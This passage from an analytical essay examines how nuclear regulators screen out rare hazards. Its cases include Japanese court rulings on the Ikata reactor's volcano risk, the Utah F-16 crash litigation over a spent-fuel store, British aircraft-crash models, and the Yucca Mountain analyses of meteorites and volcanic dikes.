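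Three residents of Yamaguchi, across the water from Ikata, lost a similar case in March 2019. The court thought that a big eruption was unlikely within the reactor's life and that the regulator's standards were adequate (The Japan Times, 2020). The residents appealed, and in January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court ordered the reactor to halt for a second time, again calling the regulator's rules unreasonable (The Japan Times, *Shikoku Electric again ordered to halt Ikata nuclear reactor over volcano risk*, 2020).

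The 2020 decision is directly relevant to the American proposal. The judges accepted that society tolerates the risk of a caldera-forming eruption, but held that the operator had to plan for the largest eruption short of that, and that Shikoku Electric's assumed ashfall was several times too low. World Nuclear News' *Second injunction keeps Ikata reactor offline* reports that the company called the decision "totally unacceptable" and insisted that it had taken account of the latest science. Another panel of the same high court lifted the order in March 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors*. By then the court had ruled against the plant, for it, against it and for it again.

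In the American case, Fiely and colleagues argue that the reactor would add almost nothing to the harm from the event itself. The Japanese regulator instead argues that the public accepts the risk of giant eruptions, because the state has no plans for them. This is weak evidence of consent. A government may have no plan because nobody has thought about the problem, or because nothing can be done for a city beside a caldera. An operator, however, can build a reactor elsewhere or close it, and the people of Kyushu may accept living near a volcano without accepting a nuclear plant within its reach.

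The claim about harm would be no stronger at Ikata. An eruption of Aso on the largest scale would destroy much of Kyushu, but many people on Shikoku and around the Inland Sea would probably survive, and a damaged Ikata would threaten them. Still, the Japanese reasoning has the advantage of making the value judgement public, so that residents could contest it and judges could disagree. A risk assessment entry that reads "screened: global catastrophe" would contain a similar judgement, but hardly anyone outside the industry would read it.

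### The American regulator's plans

The NRC was considering rare external events before the Westinghouse paper. *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, by Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, described a government-funded project at Argonne National Laboratory to work out how regulators should treat such events at advanced reactors. The agenda for an NRC meeting in 2025 included an Argonne talk on assessing them. Thompson and Munson (2024), both members of the NRC's staff, proposed in *Applying a Graded Approach and Adapting Guidance on Site Characterization* that applicants concentrate on the hazards to which their design is sensitive.

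The NRC (2026) announced a larger change on 1 July 2026, which it called its most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades. The announcement came more than two weeks before the Pittsburgh conference, so it is not a reply to Fiely and colleagues. The change follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the agency to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as wanting to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

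The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the general regulations for reactors. A draft guide, DG-1454, would sort events into these categories mainly by how often the initiating event occurs. Events beyond the design basis would get a lighter, less conservative analysis. The NRC says the new definition could also remove some "non-credible" events from consideration altogether, unless another regulation specifically addresses them.

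This would give the Westinghouse engineers part of what they want. A cut-off based on the frequency of the initiating event does not depend on how safe the rest of the plant is, so a meteorite strike would fall into the same category at an old reactor and a new one. But these categories determine what designers must analyse and which equipment needs special treatment. The sentence about baseline risk is in a separate guide on what a risk assessment must include, and the NRC does not mention it when explaining the new thresholds. A meteorite strike could therefore be too frequent to leave out of the risk assessment even if it is not credible enough to design for.

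Nieh told reporters that the commissioners might review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The new definitions would apply to applications submitted 180 days or more after the rule takes effect, and existing plants could choose to adopt them. Fiely and colleagues want the NRC and the committee that writes the industry's risk-assessment standard to settle the screening limit together. Until they do, each applicant for a new reactor must propose and defend its own adjusted limit.

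## Fighter jet crashes at a proposed nuclear waste store in Utah

Fiely and colleagues put their meteorite estimates in a conference paper, but in Utah, a company had to defend a similar estimate for fighter jet crashes in a nine-week trial against the state government, which had its own experts.

In 1997 Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of electric utilities, applied for a licence to keep spent reactor fuel above ground on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles south-west of Salt Lake City, until the government opened a permanent repository. It planned up to 4,000 storage casks, each nearly 20 feet high, on 500 concrete pads. F-16 fighter jets from Hill Air Force Base flew down the valley thousands of times a year on their way to a training range, and the State of Utah argued that one of them might crash into the casks.

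The dispute went to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges who hear contested cases for the NRC. In 2001 the NRC's commissioners had ruled that the consortium could disregard any accident with a chance of less than one in a million a year. The limit for power reactors is one in ten million, but the commissioners reasoned that an accident to a cask would do less harm. Their choice allowed the dispute to continue, because under the stricter limit the consortium would apparently have conceded that a crash was likely enough to need protection.

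### The crash formula and its inputs

NRC staff had long used one formula for aircraft crashes:

P = C × N × A / w

C is the number of crashes per mile flown by that type of aircraft, N is the number of flights per year, A is the target area in square miles and w is the width of the route in miles. Multiplying C by N gives the expected number of crashes per year along each mile of the route. The formula assumes that crashes are spread evenly across the route's width, so dividing by w gives the expected number per square mile, and multiplying by A gives the expected number that hit the target each year. The target area is larger than the ground under the casks, because a jet gliding in at a shallow angle can hit a tall object well before it would reach the ground.

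The two sides and the NRC staff agreed on the formula and the target area but disagreed about most of the rest. The figures below come from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003).

| | Consortium | Utah | NRC staff | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile flown | 2.736 × 10^-8 | 4.10 × 10^-8 | 2.736 × 10^-8 | 2.736 × 10^-8 |
| Flights per year | 5,870 | 7,040 | 3,520 | 7,040 |
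| Target area (square miles) | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| Width of route (miles) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Crashes into the site, per year | 2.15 × 10^-6 | 7.72 × 10^-6 | 1.29 × 10^-6 | 4.29 × 10^-6 |

The consortium based its crash rate on the ten years to 1998. Utah wanted the rate to cover the F-16's whole service life, including its accident-prone early years. It argued that aircraft also tend to fail more often as they near retirement, and that a new type would eventually replace the F-16. The judges accepted the consortium's rate because they saw no sign yet of a rise in crashes among ageing F-16s.

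The Air Force kept no separate count of flights through the valley, so everyone worked from records for a larger block of military airspace. The NRC put traffic at 3,871 flights in the 1998 fiscal year and 5,757 in 2000, and Hill was about to receive 12 more jets. The consortium averaged two years of traffic, while the judges used the latest and busiest year and scaled it up for the new aircraft.

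NRC staff then halved the number of flights, arguing that the jet further east in each pair was too far away to hit the site. The judges pointed out that the remaining jets would then occupy only the western half of the route, so w must be halved too, which leaves the answer unchanged.

The consortium took the width of the airspace to be the full ten miles available, but pilots kept away from the restricted area to the west and the mountains to the east, so the judges settled on six miles.

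The board's inputs give a probability of 4.29 × 10^-6 a year, or about one in 5,800 over 40 years. All four results, including the consortium's own, fail the test.

### Pilots who would steer away

The consortium's answer was a fifth factor, R, the chance that a pilot about to eject would fail to steer the aircraft away from the casks. It put the chance that a pilot in trouble would still have control at 90%, and the chance that a pilot with control would avoid the site at 95%. Then

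R = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

which cuts the estimate by 85.5%. The consortium's 2.15 × 10^-6 becomes about 3.1 × 10^-7, comfortably below one in a million.

Both percentages came from three retired senior Air Force officers. For the first, they read the Air Force's reports on 121 crashes that had destroyed F-16s. They judged that 61 of these could have happened in the kind of routine flying done over Skull Valley, and that the pilot had kept control in 58 of those 61, or 95%. Most such crashes begin with the failure of the F-16's only engine, after which the aircraft can still glide. The officers lowered the figure to 90% to be cautious.

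They reached the second percentage before looking at the accident reports and without any statistical analysis. They reasoned that pilots train to avoid built-up areas and would usually have a minute or more before ejecting, that the valley's weather is mostly clear, and that a slight turn would be enough to miss the site. They later cited 15 accident reports as examples of pilots steering clear of something on the ground. NRC staff supported them, noting that no report described a pilot who had the time and opportunity to avoid a site but failed to do so.

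The board accepted the 90% figure, finding the consortium's evidence for it stronger, "albeit just barely", but rejected the 95% figure. Utah's expert, a former F-16 pilot, testified that the cockpit, the aircraft's attitude and cloud can block the pilot's view of the ground. He also explained that pilots keep trying to restart a dead engine, because a restart would save the aircraft and spare them the dangers of ejecting, and that these attempts use up the time they would need to steer.

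Utah also presented an Air Force training video about Colonel Frank Bernard, who had stayed in a failing F-16 until he was 170 feet above the ground. The flight manual calls for ejecting no lower than 2,000 feet. The Air Force had made the video to remind pilots to follow their training, and a 1996 safety message warned crews about the same mistake. None of the consortium's three officers had ever ejected. The judges then went through the accident reports themselves and quoted pilot errors from 40 of them.

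This evidence shows that good pilots make mistakes under stress, but not how often they would fail to turn away from a building. The judges acknowledged that most of the errors happened in other phases of flight. But they did not need to find the true percentage, because the consortium had the burden of proving its own figure.

With the board's four inputs and 90% control, pilots would have to avoid the site at least 85% of the time to bring the estimate below one in a million. The 15 examples could not establish that rate. The officers had picked them to illustrate success, and most of the other reports did not show whether there had been anything on the ground to avoid. Even in a fair sample, 15 successes in 15 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%, which gives an estimate of about 1.1 in a million.

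The consortium also cited a 1987 study by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which compared crash rates over towns and countryside and concluded that pilots might avoid ground sites about half the time. The judges found its method too crude to be useful. The study would not have helped the consortium's case anyway, because a 50% avoidance rate puts even the consortium's own estimate at just under 1.2 × 10^-6.

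NRC staff tried to show that the crash estimate depended little on the exact chance of avoiding the site. They varied the chance of failing to avoid it from 1% to 20%, which they described as a twentyfold change, and found that the estimate changed by a factor of only 2.5. The judges observed that this range was equivalent to success rates of 80% to 99%, so the staff had tested only assumptions favourable to the consortium.

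The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board did not rule out a pilot avoidance factor in principle. Its more basic objection was that safety analysts normally allow for human error, whereas the consortium was relying on people acting correctly to make a design pass a test it would otherwise fail. The judges knew of no other licence that relied on human behaviour without an engineered safeguard as backup.

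### Four times a limit

The staff also argued that "one in a million" was only an order-of-magnitude guide and that 5 × 10^-6 would still pass. The judges refused to stretch the limit, and remarked that a true margin of error would extend in both directions, so a result slightly below the limit might also fail. They treated the formula as a rough screening tool, in which a hazard can be set aside if the result is far below the limit, and the applicant should examine it more closely if the result is above.

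They also considered what would happen if the estimate later proved too low. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down if air traffic grows, but a full store could not be emptied quickly. Removing 4,000 casks would take about as long as delivering them, which the consortium expected to take 20 years.

According to the NRC's press release, the consortium could proceed after the March 2003 ruling either by persuading the Air Force to fly less often or elsewhere, or by showing that the casks would withstand a crash. A statement from the Air Force had already made the first option look unlikely.

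### The cask argument

The second hearing, in 2004, lasted 16 days and was closed to the public because details of what would break a cask might help terrorists. One of the three judges was new. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005) gives the public version of the outcome, a two-to-one decision in the consortium's favour.

The majority kept the crash frequency of 4.29 × 10^-6 and multiplied it by the probability that a crash would cause damage, which the first hearing had in effect taken to be one. The consortium argued that at least 80% of crashes into the site would leave the fuel sealed. Counting only the remaining 20% gives a frequency of 0.86 × 10^-6, just below the limit.

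Each cask has more than two feet of concrete between steel shells, with the fuel inside a half-inch-thick stainless steel canister. Engineers for all three parties simulated F-16s hitting a cask at various speeds and angles. The consortium and the staff found a severe impact that the canister would survive and treated every slower or less damaging crash as harmless. In that impact the canister's steel stretched at most about an eighth as far as it takes to tear it in tests. Utah's engineer wanted to assume failure at about a fortieth of the tested value, following a standard for designing structures. The majority replied that a cautious design standard does not predict when steel will tear. That seems right as a matter of engineering, and the gap between the simulated stretching and tearing was wide enough to absorb a good deal of error in the simulations.

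The evidence was weaker on how fast a crashing F-16 would be going. The consortium relied on 57 past crashes. In about 57% of them, the engine had failed and the pilot and flight controls had followed the expected pattern, which ends in a fairly slow impact. In another 10%, the aircraft had dropped flat in a stall, also slowly. Together these are about two-thirds of the crashes, but passing the test required 77%. At two-thirds, the frequency of a release would be 1.4 × 10^-6.

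The case therefore depended on a statistical analysis of the remaining crashes. Many reports did not record the speed or angle of impact, so the consortium's analysts estimated the missing values from the crashes with complete data. They and the staff each arrived at just over 80%. Utah's statistician left out some crashes, fitted the fastest ones differently and concluded that the frequency of a release was at least 2 × 10^-6.

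The margin was narrow, since about 11 of the 57 crashes (20%) were severe and 14 would have put the result over the limit. With so small a sample, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. At 31%, the frequency would be 1.3 × 10^-6.

Judge Peter Lam, who had also sat on the first panel, dissented. According to the majority's summary, he objected to gaps in the crash data, the reach of the statistical methods and uncertainty about how stainless steel behaves when an impact permanently stretches it. He thought so many uncertain judgements could not support a result so close to the limit. The majority conceded that few crashes had complete data, but answered that the statistical techniques were standard and the correlations strong.

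Ord and colleagues' formula supports Lam's concern. Suppose every crash would break a canister if the cask analysis were wrong. A 5% chance of such an error would then be enough to raise the total probability of a broken canister above one in a million.

The majority's best reply was that the calculation overstated the danger in ways the total did not account for. It assumed that every jet would hit a cask squarely, which one expert thought exaggerated the risk about fivefold by itself. If he was right, the frequency falls to about 0.17 × 10^-6, and the chance of error could reach 20% before the total passed the limit. The calculation also assumed that a jet striking the desert short of the casks would skid into them undamaged. The majority also thought the casks might survive somewhat harder impacts than the one analysed.

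The majority also wrote that some pilots would surely try to steer away, and counted this as a further reason for confidence without giving it a number. This was consistent with the judges' position in 2003, when they rejected the 95% figure but not the idea that pilots might avoid the site. But a factor without a number can't be tested, and it would have been more useful to put a low figure on each of these allowances and include them in the sum, since the record already contained a fivefold estimate for off-centre hits.

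Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the public version of the majority's technical reasoning runs to 13 pages, against 43 in the full version, and omits the critical speed and angle. Utah's lawyers saw everything and could challenge it. The NRC (2005) reports that their motion for reconsideration failed in May 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commissioners then rejected the state's final appeals by three votes to one. The NRC issued the licence in 2006, but the Department of the Interior refused that year to approve the lease and the transport route, and the consortium never built the store.

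### British practice for aircraft

The British regulator, ONR, uses a crash rate per square kilometre instead of a rate per mile along a route. According to its guide to aircraft crashes, operators start with a background rate for each type of aircraft, add the effect of nearby airfields, and multiply the result by the target area. They must add up the target areas of all the relevant buildings on a site, even where the buildings have separate safety cases. They also may not split light aircraft, helicopters and airliners into separate hazards so that each falls below the screening level of 10^-7 a year.

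Most British operators use the Byrne model, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority first developed in the 1980s. ONR's predecessor set up an expert panel in 2012 to look for improvements. The panel compared 18 models, found none clearly better, and agreed that Byrne's was fit for purpose.

A review for the regulator by the government's Health and Safety Laboratory and transport researchers at Loughborough University was less reassuring. *A Review and Statistical Modelling of Accidental Aircraft Crashes within Great Britain* (2014) describes the Byrne model as suitable for national averages but "not a good model" for a specific location. The model gave no measure of its uncertainty. For flights near Lydd airport in Kent, its crash probabilities for take-off and landing both fell outside the range the reviewers calculated. One was too low and the other too high, so the total was about right.

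The reviewers recommended that operators use the upper 95% limit in safety arguments. This would considerably raise the crash rate used for large transport aircraft, because so few have crashed in Britain. The estimated background rate in England is 0.04 × 10^-5 per square kilometre per year, and the upper limit is almost five times higher. ONR's guide, updated in 2024, still relies mainly on the Byrne model. It lists the small amount of crash data as the model's main limitation and tells inspectors to check that operators have allowed for it. The industry last reviewed its crash rates in 2008.

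Aircraft crashes are also hard to dismiss on frequency alone in Britain. The reviewers' average English rates for light aircraft, helicopters and transport aircraft add up to 4.7 × 10^-5 crashes per square kilometre per year. At that rate, the crash frequency at a site falls below 10^-7 per year only if its target area is smaller than about 2,100 square metres, roughly a third of a football pitch. Flying restrictions lower the rate around real sites, but an operator with a large site will often have to show that the buildings can withstand an impact.

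The board's inputs imply that F-16s would crash in Skull Valley at about 1.2 × 10^-5 per square kilometre per year, roughly a quarter of the English figure. But nearly two-thirds of the English crashes involve light aircraft, which do far less damage than a fighter jet. In Utah, the consortium had ruled out light aircraft as a hazard before the trial by showing that the casks would withstand them.

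The United States and Britain also treat deliberate crashes differently. The Utah judges could not consider them, because the NRC's commissioners address terrorism with other federal agencies, outside licensing hearings. In Britain, the external hazards inspectors cover malicious aircraft crashes, and an operator cannot exclude them for being infrequent. Britain also keeps its definition of the threat secret.

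### Storms, climate and a lower bar

In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington considered another external hazard that the NRC had chosen not to examine further. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club had sued over a 2024 rule on environmental reviews for renewing reactor licences. The two campaign groups argued that the NRC should have considered how climate change could raise the risk of an accident by making severe windstorms more frequent and flooding worse. Three judges unanimously rejected the challenge.

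The NRC had declined to model future storms, arguing that high winds, floods and similar events contributed much less to the risk in current data than earthquakes and fires. It also said that its overall estimate included a large margin for uncertainty, that existing rules already required plants to withstand natural hazards, and that it could act if circumstances changed. The court found "no basis to conclude that the Commission acted arbitrarily".

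The appeals court applied a test that was much easier to pass than the licensing board's in Utah. The board heard witnesses, chose its own value for each input and put the burden of proof on the company that wanted to dismiss the hazard. The court asked whether the NRC's explanation was reasonable under the law on environmental reviews. It did not decide how often severe storms will occur, so its ruling is not evidence that the NRC's estimate is correct.

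Some of the NRC's reasons are probably sound. If storms account for 2% of a plant's risk, tripling their frequency adds only 4% to the total. That argument works for an average plant, but it could be wrong for a coastal one whose flood defences would fail abruptly in a storm slightly worse than the worst expected today. The appeal to existing rules is partly circular, because a plant designed to withstand the worst expected storm is safe from storms only if that estimate is high enough. The promise to act later depends on someone noticing the change in time.

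Beyond Nuclear complained that the decision lets the NRC ignore harsher weather while it extends licences to 60 or 80 years. The NRC renewed the licences of 13 reactors in 2025. Renewal typically adds 20 years to a reactor's original 40, so many of these plants are now licensed for years in which current storm records may be a poor guide.

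## Volcanoes and meteorites at the Yucca Mountain waste repository

The Skull Valley consortium planned to hold spent fuel only until the government opened a permanent repository. The intended site was Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert about 90 miles north-west of Las Vegas. In 2008 the Department of Energy (DOE) applied to the NRC for permission to build the repository there. It proposed to put about 11,000 metal packages of waste in tunnels roughly 300 metres below the surface, then seal the shafts and ramps.

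The Utah judges considered 40 years of air traffic, but DOE had to show that people living near the mountain would be safe for 10,000 years, and rules then in draft extended the period to a million. For nearly all of that time there may be nobody there to notice a problem, so the safety case can't rely on a regulator stepping in later, which is what the NRC relied on when it declined to model future storms.

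### A list with 374 entries

DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the application, starts from a list of every feature, event and process that might affect the buried waste. A feature is an object or condition, such as a waste package. An event, such as molten rock entering a tunnel, is brief compared with the life of the repository. A process, such as corrosion, acts slowly throughout that life.

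DOE's analysts started with an international database kept by the Nuclear Energy Agency and added ideas from brainstorming sessions and from diagrams of how the site could change. Their list had 328 entries when DOE recommended the site and 374 in the application, though some of the increase came from splitting old entries.

Screening only covers hazards that someone has listed, so the project also drew up a separate list by a different method. Analysts broke the repository's functions into smaller and smaller parts, asked what each part depended on, and compared the result with the main list. This is a better check than rereading the main list, although both lists came from the same project.

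*Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* (2008) gives the reasons for each decision. It was written by Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory that did much of the science for DOE. The main part runs to more than 1,170 pages, about three for each entry. Each entry has a number, a name, a description and the decision to include or exclude, followed by the technical reasoning and data sources.

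The record is also thorough enough that readers can see its mistakes. In a set of changes issued in April 2008, Sandia National Laboratories replaced incorrect text about why the analysts had excluded poor quality control during design and construction.

### Three grounds for exclusion

The first ground for excluding a hazard is low probability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), DOE's assessments "shall not include consideration of very unlikely features, events, or processes", meaning those with less than one chance in 100 million (10^-8) of occurring per year. DOE must leave these out even if an analyst thinks they belong in the calculation, whereas the reactor limits allow an analyst to drop a hazard but don't require it.

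An earlier wording, in NRC's *Limits on performance assessments*, set the threshold at one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The yearly rate is the same, but the change of wording matters over longer periods. An event with a probability of 10^-8 a year has a 1% chance of happening within a million years, and DOE applied its exclusions from the first 10,000 years to the rest of the period.

A second threshold, one chance in 100,000 a year, excludes less rare events from two of the three tests that the repository must pass. These two tests cover groundwater and a future driller who accidentally breaks into the waste. The chance of molten rock reaching the repository lies between the two thresholds, so this event counts only towards the radiation dose to a person living nearby.

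The second ground is low consequence, which lets DOE leave out an entry if doing so would not significantly change the estimated dose or release during the first 10,000 years. Most of the excluded geological entries, including mountain building and erosion, fall under low consequence, but ice sheets fall under low probability.

The third ground for exclusion is regulation. The rules specify what sort of site and exposed person DOE must assume, so the analysts did not have to predict social change or consider whether the collapse of society might leave the tunnels unsealed.

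The grounds for exclusion overlap, which the summary table does not show. For some entries, DOE thought the probability extremely low but could not calculate it well enough to exclude them on that ground. The analysts then judged the consequences qualitatively, allowing for how unlikely they thought the event was, and recorded the exclusion as "low consequence". Combining probability and consequence is sound in principle, since risk is their product. But a reader who sees only the label may conclude that the event would be harmless, when the analysts meant that it was improbable.

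DOE's argument about poor quality control has a different weakness. DOE accepts that poor quality control could significantly change the conditions on which the analysis depends, but says that administrative and procedural controls will keep the work within those conditions. The calculation allows for packages that fail early because of manufacturing or handling defects. For other lapses, the argument assumes that the organisation will work as planned, even though that is in doubt.

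Nye County, where the mountain stands, commissioned a review in 2000 of how the project was then screening disruptive events. The review listed general assumptions behind the screening, including that the Earth's crust at the site would keep deforming at today's rate and that the builders would follow the design. Each such assumption supports many screening decisions, so if one were wrong, exclusions that look separate would lose their justification together.

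### The meteorite

DOE excluded meteorite strikes from its safety case. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories calculated how often an impact would dig a crater above the waste, using the coordinates of the tunnels and published data on the speed of incoming objects. They took the relation between an impact's energy and the width of its crater from a 1977 graph. Sandia added that source to the project's record of references in a correction in April 2009, months after DOE had applied for the licence.

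The approach resembles one in Hartmann (1979), *Long-Term Meteorite Hazards to Buried Nuclear Waste*. Hartmann, a planetary scientist, used one equation to relate a crater's width to the energy of the impact and another to calculate the rate at which craters above a given width cover the ground. A graph showed how deeply a crater of each width disturbs the rock. Hartmann noted that most of the crater data came from explosions and that estimates of the energy differed by a factor of two or three.

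A rough calculation shows that an error of this size does not matter. Meteor Crater in Arizona, which an iron object about 50 metres wide dug some 50,000 years ago, is 1.2 kilometres across and about 170 metres deep. By the same proportions, a crater reaching down 300 metres would be around 1.5 to 2 kilometres wide and need an object at least 75 metres across. The impact formula from the Westinghouse calculation gives one such object every 1,200 years or so, somewhere on Earth. The tunnels lie under roughly five square kilometres, about a hundred-millionth of the Earth's surface, so the frequency of a hit is

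8 × 10^-4 × 10^-8 = 8 × 10^-12 a year

or about 1,200 times below the limit. Impacts that land beside the tunnels and still break into them might triple this figure. A threefold error in the energy would change it by a factor of about 2.4. Neither comes close to closing the gap.

The exclusion would also hold if the reasoning about depth were badly wrong. Suppose that any object wider than 10 metres could reach the waste. Objects of that size hit the Earth about once every eleven years, so the frequency for the repository would be about 9 × 10^-10 a year, a tenth of the 10^-8 limit. The estimate would reach the limit only if it included objects as small as four metres wide, most of which break up in the air. In the terms Ord and colleagues use, the crude estimate puts an upper bound on the risk if the detailed argument fails.

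DOE does not need to argue that a meteorite impact would do far more harm than the waste it released, and that argument would be weak here. An object 75 metres wide would devastate thinly populated desert, but it could scatter waste over people living beyond the damaged area.

Sweden's safety case does use that argument. The waste company SKB plans to bury copper canisters about 500 metres down in the bedrock at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. Its 2011 safety assessment sets a meteorite strike aside because a large enough impact is extremely unlikely, and because the impact itself would do more harm than the radiation it released. The low probability is enough to justify this. By the same proportions, a crater 500 metres deep would require an object about 125 metres wide, and objects that size arrive about a third as often as those 75 metres wide. The comparison of harms adds little, for the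 same reason as in Nevada.

### Ten experts and a few small volcanoes

Volcanic activity was much harder to dismiss. Huge eruptions built the mountain between about 15 and 11 million years ago. Later eruptions were smaller and produced basalt, a dark lava, in generally declining volumes. But the youngest volcano nearby, Lathrop Wells, erupted only about 80,000 years ago, and others less than about two and a half million years old stand in Crater Flat, the basin just west of the ridge.

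Basalt rises through the crust in dikes, which are thin, steep sheets of magma that can run for kilometres. If a dike cut through the repository, magma could flow into the tunnels and damage the waste packages, and in some cases an eruption would also carry waste to the surface and spread it in a cloud of ash. DOE had to estimate how often a dike would cross the waste area. There were too few volcanoes to estimate this from a simple count, and specialists disagreed about where new ones were likely to form.

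DOE used a formal expert elicitation, a procedure for converting specialists' judgements into probabilities. Between February and December 1995, a panel of ten experts attended four workshops and went on two field trips to examine the volcanoes. The first three workshops covered the data and the competing models, with talks by outside researchers. Interviewers then questioned each expert individually. At the fourth workshop, the experts saw one another's preliminary answers and could revise their own.

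The organisers told the panel that they expected disagreement and wanted to measure uncertainty, not remove it. They asked each expert to weigh all the evidence rather than defend a favourite theory. Both instructions address known faults of expert panels, whose members may follow a confident colleague or argue for their own published work.

Each expert built a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever the evidence allows more than one answer. One set of branches might represent eruptions coming at a steady rate, in clusters, or less and less often. An expert who thought a steady rate most likely could give that branch a probability of 60% and divide the remaining 40% between the other two. Further branches covered where volcanoes form, how many past events to count, and the length and direction of dikes.

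For every path through a tree, the analysts divided the region into squares one kilometre wide. They multiplied the yearly rate of new volcanic events in each square by the chance that a dike starting there would reach the repository. For example, a square with an expected rate of one event in 100 million years, where 2% of dikes would reach the waste, contributes 2 × 10^-10 a year. The analysts added the contributions from all the squares to get the frequency for that path, then used the branch weights to combine the paths into a probability distribution for each expert.

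DOE then averaged the ten distributions, giving each expert equal weight. The mean was 1.5 × 10^-8 a year. DOE later recalculated the mean for a new tunnel layout, without reconvening the panel, and got 1.7 × 10^-8 a year, or about one chance in 5,900 over 10,000 years. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from 7.4 × 10^-10 to 5.5 × 10^-8, a 74-fold range.

DOE reports that most of this range comes from individual experts' uncertainty about their own models rather than from differences between them. The largest single source was the statistical difficulty of estimating a rate from a handful of volcanoes. This supports the process, because ten overconfident experts would have given narrow estimates that were far apart. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the mean is right, because all ten had studied the same volcanoes in the same workshops.

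### Higher estimates

DOE's application lists seven other sets of estimates published from 1982 to 2000. Most of the values lie between 10^-8 and 5 × 10^-8, and DOE takes this clustering as a sign that its figure is robust. The clustering is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies rely on much the same volcanoes and the geologist Bruce Crowe is lead author of three of them.

Two of the sets contain much higher values. One model in Ho and Smith (1998) gives 3.14 × 10^-7 per year, about 18 times the panel's mean. It places future volcanic events inside a small zone around Yucca Mountain, so about 11% of them hit the repository. Dividing the estimate by 11% gives a rate of about three events per million years. At that rate, the panel's figure would require only about 0.6% of events to hit, so the two sides differ mainly over where volcanoes will appear. Connor and colleagues (2000)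 reached 10^-7 per year by assuming that dike systems can be up to 20 kilometres long, that five events occur in the region per million years, and that the density of the crust influences where magma rises.

DOE replied that figures near 10^-7 come from unusually small zones or unusually long dikes. Its own experts had mostly drawn the active zone around the south-western part of Crater Flat, where the crust has stretched furthest and most of the younger volcanoes lie. The repository is just outside that zone. This reading of the geology is reasonable, but it depends on a boundary that the experts drew after seeing where the volcanoes were.

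DOE could test another objection by drilling. Magnetic surveys had found anomalies under the desert that might be buried volcanoes, and counting them all as young raised the estimate to 2.5 × 10^-8. After a more detailed survey in 2004, geologists drilled into some of the anomalies. The youngest basalt they found was 3.9 million years old, and none east of the repository was younger than about five million years. This is the best evidence in DOE's favour, because the drilling could have shown that the panel had missed recent activity and did not.

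The highest claimed probability of volcanic disruption of the repository was 10^-6 a year. In *Reduced Likelihood of Volcanic Disruption of a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2007), Coleman of the NRC and Marsh of Johns Hopkins University wrote that an earlier analysis of past volcanic activity had raised "serious doubts" about that figure.

A rate as high as 10^-6 a year is hard to reconcile with the geological record. The rock around the tunnels is about 13 million years old, so at that rate about 13 dikes should have cut through the waste area since the rock formed. The table gives the expected number of dikes for each estimate and the chance that there would be none, assuming a constant rate.

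| Estimate | Frequency per year | Dikes expected in 13 million years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's mean | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Connor and colleagues, highest | 10^-7 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Ho and Smith, highest | 3.14 × 10^-7 | 4 | 2% |
| Highest claim | 10^-6 | 13 | 0.0002% |

If there are no basalt dikes in the waste area, the highest claim is untenable and Ho and Smith's top figure is doubtful. Connor and colleagues' figure is consistent with this, since an absence of dikes would be unsurprising at 10^-7. The rate has probably fallen over the period, which strengthens the evidence against the high figures. The test could not refute someone who believes that volcanoes have recently moved towards the mountain, because it assumes a constant rate.

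### A cut-off in the middle of an estimate

The estimated volcanic frequency is 1.7 times the limit, with a range that extends from far below the limit to well above it. DOE's rule is to compare the mean of the distribution with the limit, so it kept the volcano in the assessment. If the rule had used the median, DOE would probably have had to drop it. If the distribution is lognormal, the range implies a median of about 6 × 10^-9 and a chance of over 60% that the true frequency is below the limit.

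The mean is the better choice because it equals the probability of the event once the experts' uncertainty is taken into account. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be 10^-7 or 10^-9 per year. The chance of a dike next year is then about 5 × 10^-8, the average of the two, and this is the figure that matters to a person living near the mountain.

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. If one of the ten experts had given Ho and Smith's 3.14 × 10^-7 and the other nine had averaged 1.7 × 10^-8, the panel's mean would have risen to 4.7 × 10^-8. Whoever chooses the panel therefore has considerable influence over whether a hazard falls above or below the threshold. Weighting the experts equally at least stops the organisers from adjusting the result after seeing the estimates.

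How an event is defined can also determine whether it is excluded. DOE estimates that 28% of the dikes crossing the repository would also erupt through it. Such eruptions have a frequency of about 4.8 × 10^-9 a year, half the limit below which events can be excluded, so an analyst who listed them as a separate event could have excluded the case in which ash carries waste into the air. DOE treated the eruption as part of the larger event, a dike crossing the repository, and kept it. For the same reason, ONR in Britain forbids operators to split aircraft crashes into categories infrequent enough to exclude. DOE applied the exclusion rules to whole classes of events as well as to single entries, which guards against some of this splitting.

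The same cutoff matters less for earthquakes, because they lie on a continuous hazard curve. DOE followed the curve down to 10^-8 a year, where the ground around the waste would move at about four metres per second, and left out only the stronger motions beyond that point. For a single event such as a dike, a small change in the estimated probability can decide whether DOE fully calculates the effects of magma flooding the tunnels or leaves them out.

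Wrongly excluding an event is worse than wrongly including one. Including an event whose true frequency is slightly below the cutoff takes some modelling time but adds little to the result, because DOE multiplies the event's dose by its probability. Excluding an event whose true frequency is above the cutoff removes all of its harm from the estimate. The rule would be safer if analysts could keep a borderline event with a rough high estimate, as they do for fires in reactors. As written, it stops them from doing so once the mean falls below 10^-8, however wide the uncertainty.

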